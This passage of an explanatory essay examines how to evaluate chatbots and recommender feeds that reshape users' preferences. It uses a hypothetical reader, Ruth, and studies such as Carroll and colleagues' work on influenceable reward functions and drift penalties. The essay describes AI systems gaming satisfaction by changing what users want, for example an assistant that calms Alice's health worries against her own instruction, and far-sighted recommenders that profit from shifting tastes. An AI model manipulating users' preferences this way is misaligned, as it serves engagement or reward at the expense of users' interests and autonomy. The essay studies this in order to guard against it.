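| Moderate tuning | 21 | $6 | 0.00 |
| Strong tuning | 26 | $4 | +0.08 |

In these invented results, light tuning helps users, and anything stronger leaves them worse off than light tuning does, by both measures. A company that offered the moderate version would be responsible for a shortfall of $3 a month. The measures give different results for the strong version's total harm, because users are lonelier than they would be without a chatbot but still value having it. An evaluator should report both results, since choosing between them means deciding what counts as welfare.

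The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5 percent threshold, researchers need about this many people in each:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations requires about 390 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.06, the size of the Facebook effect, requires about 4,360 per group, or nearly 22,000 across the five groups. The Facebook experiment had close to that number, and a company with millions of users could easily recruit as many. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with an openly available model.

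After the three months, the researchers could switch half of the users in each chatbot group to a different version for a few weeks, then ask those users which of the two they wanted to keep. People who had used only the strongly tuned chatbot would then have something to compare it with.

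## Judging a system that changes what its users want

Someone who has used a strongly tuned chatbot for three months may choose to keep it because those months changed what they want from a conversation. A feed can have the same effect. Suppose a woman named Ruth joins a reading app because she loves long articles. The app also shows short clips, and it shows more of them each time she watches one. A year later, Ruth prefers the clips, finds long articles tedious and sincerely approves of the feed. An evaluator asked her before and after that year what a month of each would be worth to her:

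| Ruth's preferences | Long articles | Short clips | Effect of moving to clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feed | $10 | $2 | −$8 |
| After a year with it | $3 | $12 | +$9 |
| Both must agree | | | No verdict |

Ruth isn't making a mistake in Bernheim's sense. She knows what articles and clips are like and how long she spends on them, so correcting her beliefs wouldn't change her choice. She doesn't have a self-control problem either. Someone with that problem might watch clips at midnight and set a limit on Sunday, but on Sunday Ruth looks forward to a week of clips. Habit may have helped cause the change, but that alone doesn't show harm.

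### Why a late test can find no harm

Researchers who first meet Ruth after the change will get results that favor the feed. She will demand money to give it up, turn down a time limit and probably feel worse during a month away. If they let her try an article feed for a few weeks, she may well ask for the clips back.

The experiment on X, in which switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effects of switching it on, shows how much the starting point matters. Gauthier and colleagues report these shares of people with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky:

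| Feed before the experiment | Assigned to chronological feed | Assigned to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | 40.2% | 41.0% |

Researchers who studied only the people in the bottom row would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect on this opinion. Those people may have differed from the others to begin with, and a changed opinion of a foreign president isn't a harm to the user. But a late test of Ruth's tastes could miss an effect in the same way.

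### What the user wanted before

Judging the feed by Ruth's earlier preferences is appealing because the company can't improve its results by making her easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this standard and seven others. A reward function is a formula that scores what happens according to someone's preferences. AI developers usually treat it as fixed, but this paper lets it change over time, including in response to the AI's actions.

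Education is a problem for the earlier-preference standard. A student who finds novels boring may take a literature course and come to love them. Both the course and the years of reading that follow are a waste of time by the student's original preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves those initial preferences will encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

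The standard also leaves some incentives to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

### What the user wants afterward

People often judge things better in hindsight, which is a reason to prefer Ruth's later view. Carroll and colleagues point out that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this standard, because people rate a reply after it has had its effect on them.

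An AI system can satisfy its users by changing what they want. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant maximizes her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than changing her diet. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

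In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar objection to judging policies by whether they satisfy people's desires. In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. If only his present desires count, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. If people's preferences adapted to anything, every policy would satisfy them. By the same standard, a company whose feed could make people like anything would never need to improve it.

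Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he used the term narrowly, for an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting what one can't have. Ruth's case is different because she could still read long articles, but her later approval is open to the same doubt.

Her new preferences still have some value despite that doubt. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers completely dismiss even preferences that people have scaled back to fit their circumstances. Ruth enjoys the clips, and taking them away now would be a loss to her.

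### Adding up the years

An evaluator could instead judge each month by Ruth's preferences that month. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained to maximize long-run engagement roughly follow this standard, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Suppose Ruth's tastes change after one month of clips. That month is worth $8 less to her than a month of articles. Every later month of clips is worth $12, which is $2 more than she would have got from articles if her tastes had stayed the same. Over n months, the total effect of changing her is:

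−$8 + $2 × (n − 1)

The total reaches zero after five months and is $14 after a year. A system will therefore change Ruth if it plans a year ahead, but not if it plans one month ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting where a change in preferences is permanent. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause it. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because clickbait brings reward immediately.

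In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) proposes that people facing choices that may change them, such as whether to become a parent, use a weighted average of their past, present and future values. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post on the idea, treats a person as a collective of selves who take turns making its decisions. On this view, the current self owes something to the future selves who will live with the results, and perhaps also to past selves who made sacrifices for its sake.

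If Ruth's earlier preferences get weight w and her later ones get the rest, the advantage of articles over clips is:

8w − 9(1 − w) = 17w − 9

Articles score higher if w is above 9/17, or about 53 percent. But Pettigrew's theory is meant for people making their own decisions, and it becomes less attractive when a company helps create the future self. The company could shift the result toward clips by changing Ruth more. If the feed made her value clips at $30, articles would score higher only if her earlier preferences had a weight above 77 percent.

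### Requiring every set of preferences to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that they call unambiguous desirability. A system passes if:

value of using the system, judged by θ ≥ value of the system doing nothing, judged by θ

for every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have. Among the systems that pass, a designer should choose one that can't be improved by the lights of some preferences without getting worse by others.

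The rule allows some influence on what users want. Suppose that being able to speak Spanish is worth $10 a month to someone before they use a language app and $30 a month afterward, and the app costs them $5 a month in money and effort. If these are the only preferences they could come to have, the app passes even though it changed what they value. Ruth's feed fails because, judged by her earlier preferences, she would be better off without it.

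The drawback is that doing nothing always passes and is often the only option that does. In *Constructive Alignment*, a proposal for governing how AI changes preferences, Kanwal and Tran (2026) expect that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. If no action passes, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

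Bernheim's unambiguous choice rule also requires unanimity, but it lets an analyst first exclude choices that rest on a proven mistake. Carroll and colleagues' rule counts every reachable set of preferences, including those a person could acquire only through deception. If some feed could make Ruth hate reading, their rule could reject an improvement to her articles because of the preferences she would then have, even if she never acquires them.

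When there is no agreement, Bernheim's rule leaves the options unranked, so the company usually keeps its product as it is. The other rule requires the system to do nothing, so the company bears the burden of proof.

### What the user would have wanted without the system

Ruth might have lost her patience for long articles regardless of the feed, for instance if she had a baby that year. Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence as a difference from how preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. An evaluator could judge the feed by the preferences Ruth would have developed in that case, which allows for her growing up and changing her mind.

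It is hard to say what a user's preferences would have been without the system. Without this app, Ruth might have joined a book club or moved to a rival app with even more clips. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for a teaching system may be a human tutor instead of no teaching at all. They add that a comparison with no intervention is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful path. For example, if an app helps a gambler lose the urge to gamble, this standard counts the app as harmful, because he would otherwise have kept wanting to gamble and the app does nothing to satisfy that want.

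### Whether the user approves of the change

How Ruth's preferences changed may matter more than what they are now. A Buddhist who trains himself to want less changes his desires on purpose, while in Elster's account a blind drive changes the fox's desires without his knowledge. Ruth might be content to learn that she had just discovered some excellent clips, but she might object if she learned that the app had been hiding articles because clips kept her watching longer.

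This standard can permit education without permitting all conditioning, but the same process that changes people's tastes can also change what they approve of. Kanwal and Tran propose asking whether people, looking back, would endorse the whole course of events. Ruth would, and she might no longer care how it happened. Kanwal and Tran therefore add requirements such as limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, and a ban on increasing the factual errors behind those preferences.

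Asking for approval at every step doesn't solve the problem. Von Weizsäcker studies sequences of changes that each look like an improvement to the person at the time in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013). If preferences are "adaptive", meaning roughly that people grow fonder of what they have, these sequences never lead back to their starting point. Economists can then rank a person's situations even though the person's preferences change. But a feed could lead a user from 20-minute articles to 30-second clips through steps the user welcomes one by one, and on this approach the clips would count as better.

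Asking users for their approval before a system changes what they want avoids counting approval that the change itself produced, but people can't always foresee what they will come to value. A teenager may refuse music lessons that they would be grateful for at 30.

### Recording preferences before exposure

Whichever standard evaluators adopt, they usually lack a record of what people wanted at the start. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record from OpenAI and MIT's four-week ChatGPT trial. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so they could say yes to both.

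| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial differences between the groups, personal conversations still shifted people's preferences toward AI and away from humans, compared with non-personal ones. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it can't show how preferences would have developed without one. The researchers also recorded only what people said they would choose, not whom they later confided in.

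Some of the shift may have been learning. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience, then assigned the partner at random. Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. People who had asked for a human but got the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. If they had underestimated it, their new choice is better informed, and what they value for its own sake may not have changed. An evaluator should therefore record users' beliefs as well as their preferences.

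Some changes in belief are harder to call learning. In the month-long trials of relationship-seeking chatbots, users came to see the chatbots as more like a friend than a tool, and their views on whether AI is conscious also changed.

### Keeping some users unexposed

A company could give a random 1 percent of new users a feed without personalized ranking and leave them on it for several years. Their preferences would show how people's tastes develop without the ranking, although friends who use it would still influence them. The comparison has to begin when people join, because existing users may already have changed. It should also last longer than the seven weeks of the X experiment. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly while political identities take much longer to change.

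Suppose long articles fall from 80 to 20 percent of people's choices under the ranked feed, and from 80 to 70 percent in the unexposed group. The ranking then accounts for 50 points of the 60-point drop. Kanwal and Tran would cap this kind of difference, both at each moment and in total, but they leave open the size of the caps, which depends on a judgment about how much influence is acceptable.

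Many existing measures of drift have no such comparison. *MEMOIR* (2026), for example, uses Amazon reviews to track how much the product categories people choose shift over time, how much their average ratings vary and how many new items they try. These figures measure change but don't identify its cause.

People's answers also vary for other reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examined unstable judgments about who should receive a kidney, distinguishes legitimate changes of mind from random variation and from changes that a designer might want to ignore. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that people may judge the same output differently after their standards change, and that most data on how people judge AI come from a single point in time. Evaluators can account for much of this variation by showing both groups the same unlabeled articles and clips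 each year. Random variation should then affect the two groups about equally.

### Estimating drift before launch

By the time a company has compared two groups for several years, its feed may have changed what millions of people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting such changes before they happen. A model is trained on past records of what users saw and chose to learn how preferences respond to recommendations. The company can then use the model to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.

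The researchers measure drift by comparing the value of the chosen items under the new preferences with their value under preferences they consider safe. Ruth's clips are worth $12 by her new preferences and $2 by her original ones, so her drift is $10. They also use the preferences people would develop from random recommendations, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. If random recommendations would have led Ruth to value the clips at $5, her drift by this measure is $7.

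They tested the idea on simulated users whose true preferences they knew:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans far ahead, with a penalty for drift | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty scores highest of the three when judged only by users' current preferences, but slightly below zero when judged by their original preferences. The penalized version does well in the last two columns partly because Carroll and colleagues trained it to raise those scores.

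When the researchers had to estimate these values from records, they still ranked the far-sighted recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm. They estimated the unpenalized one's value at 1.28 by users' original preferences, but the true value was −0.08. Real people would be harder to predict, and the researchers had built a setting in which recommenders benefited from changing users' preferences. The method is better suited to flagging a recommender for closer review than to approving one for launch.

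### Asking people which changes they would accept

Before Ruth joined, the company could have asked how she would feel if she preferred clips a year later, and whether it would matter to her why. Existing surveys give some hints of how people might answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or distrusted its neutrality. The other 82 percent may have had no opinion, so their answers don't amount to consent.

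Some people act on such objections without being asked. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who ignore some recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting, and cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically. If Ruth had skipped clips she expected to enjoy because she didn't want to become someone who watches clips, that would have been evidence against the change.

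An advance answer is most useful when it sets a condition that someone can check. Suppose Ruth had said she wouldn't mind coming to prefer clips, as long as the app kept showing her good articles. The company could check its records to see whether the app did. It could also have kept the supply of articles constant for a random group of the users who gave the same answer. If their tastes shifted toward clips as much as the other users' tastes did, hiding articles didn't cause the shift.
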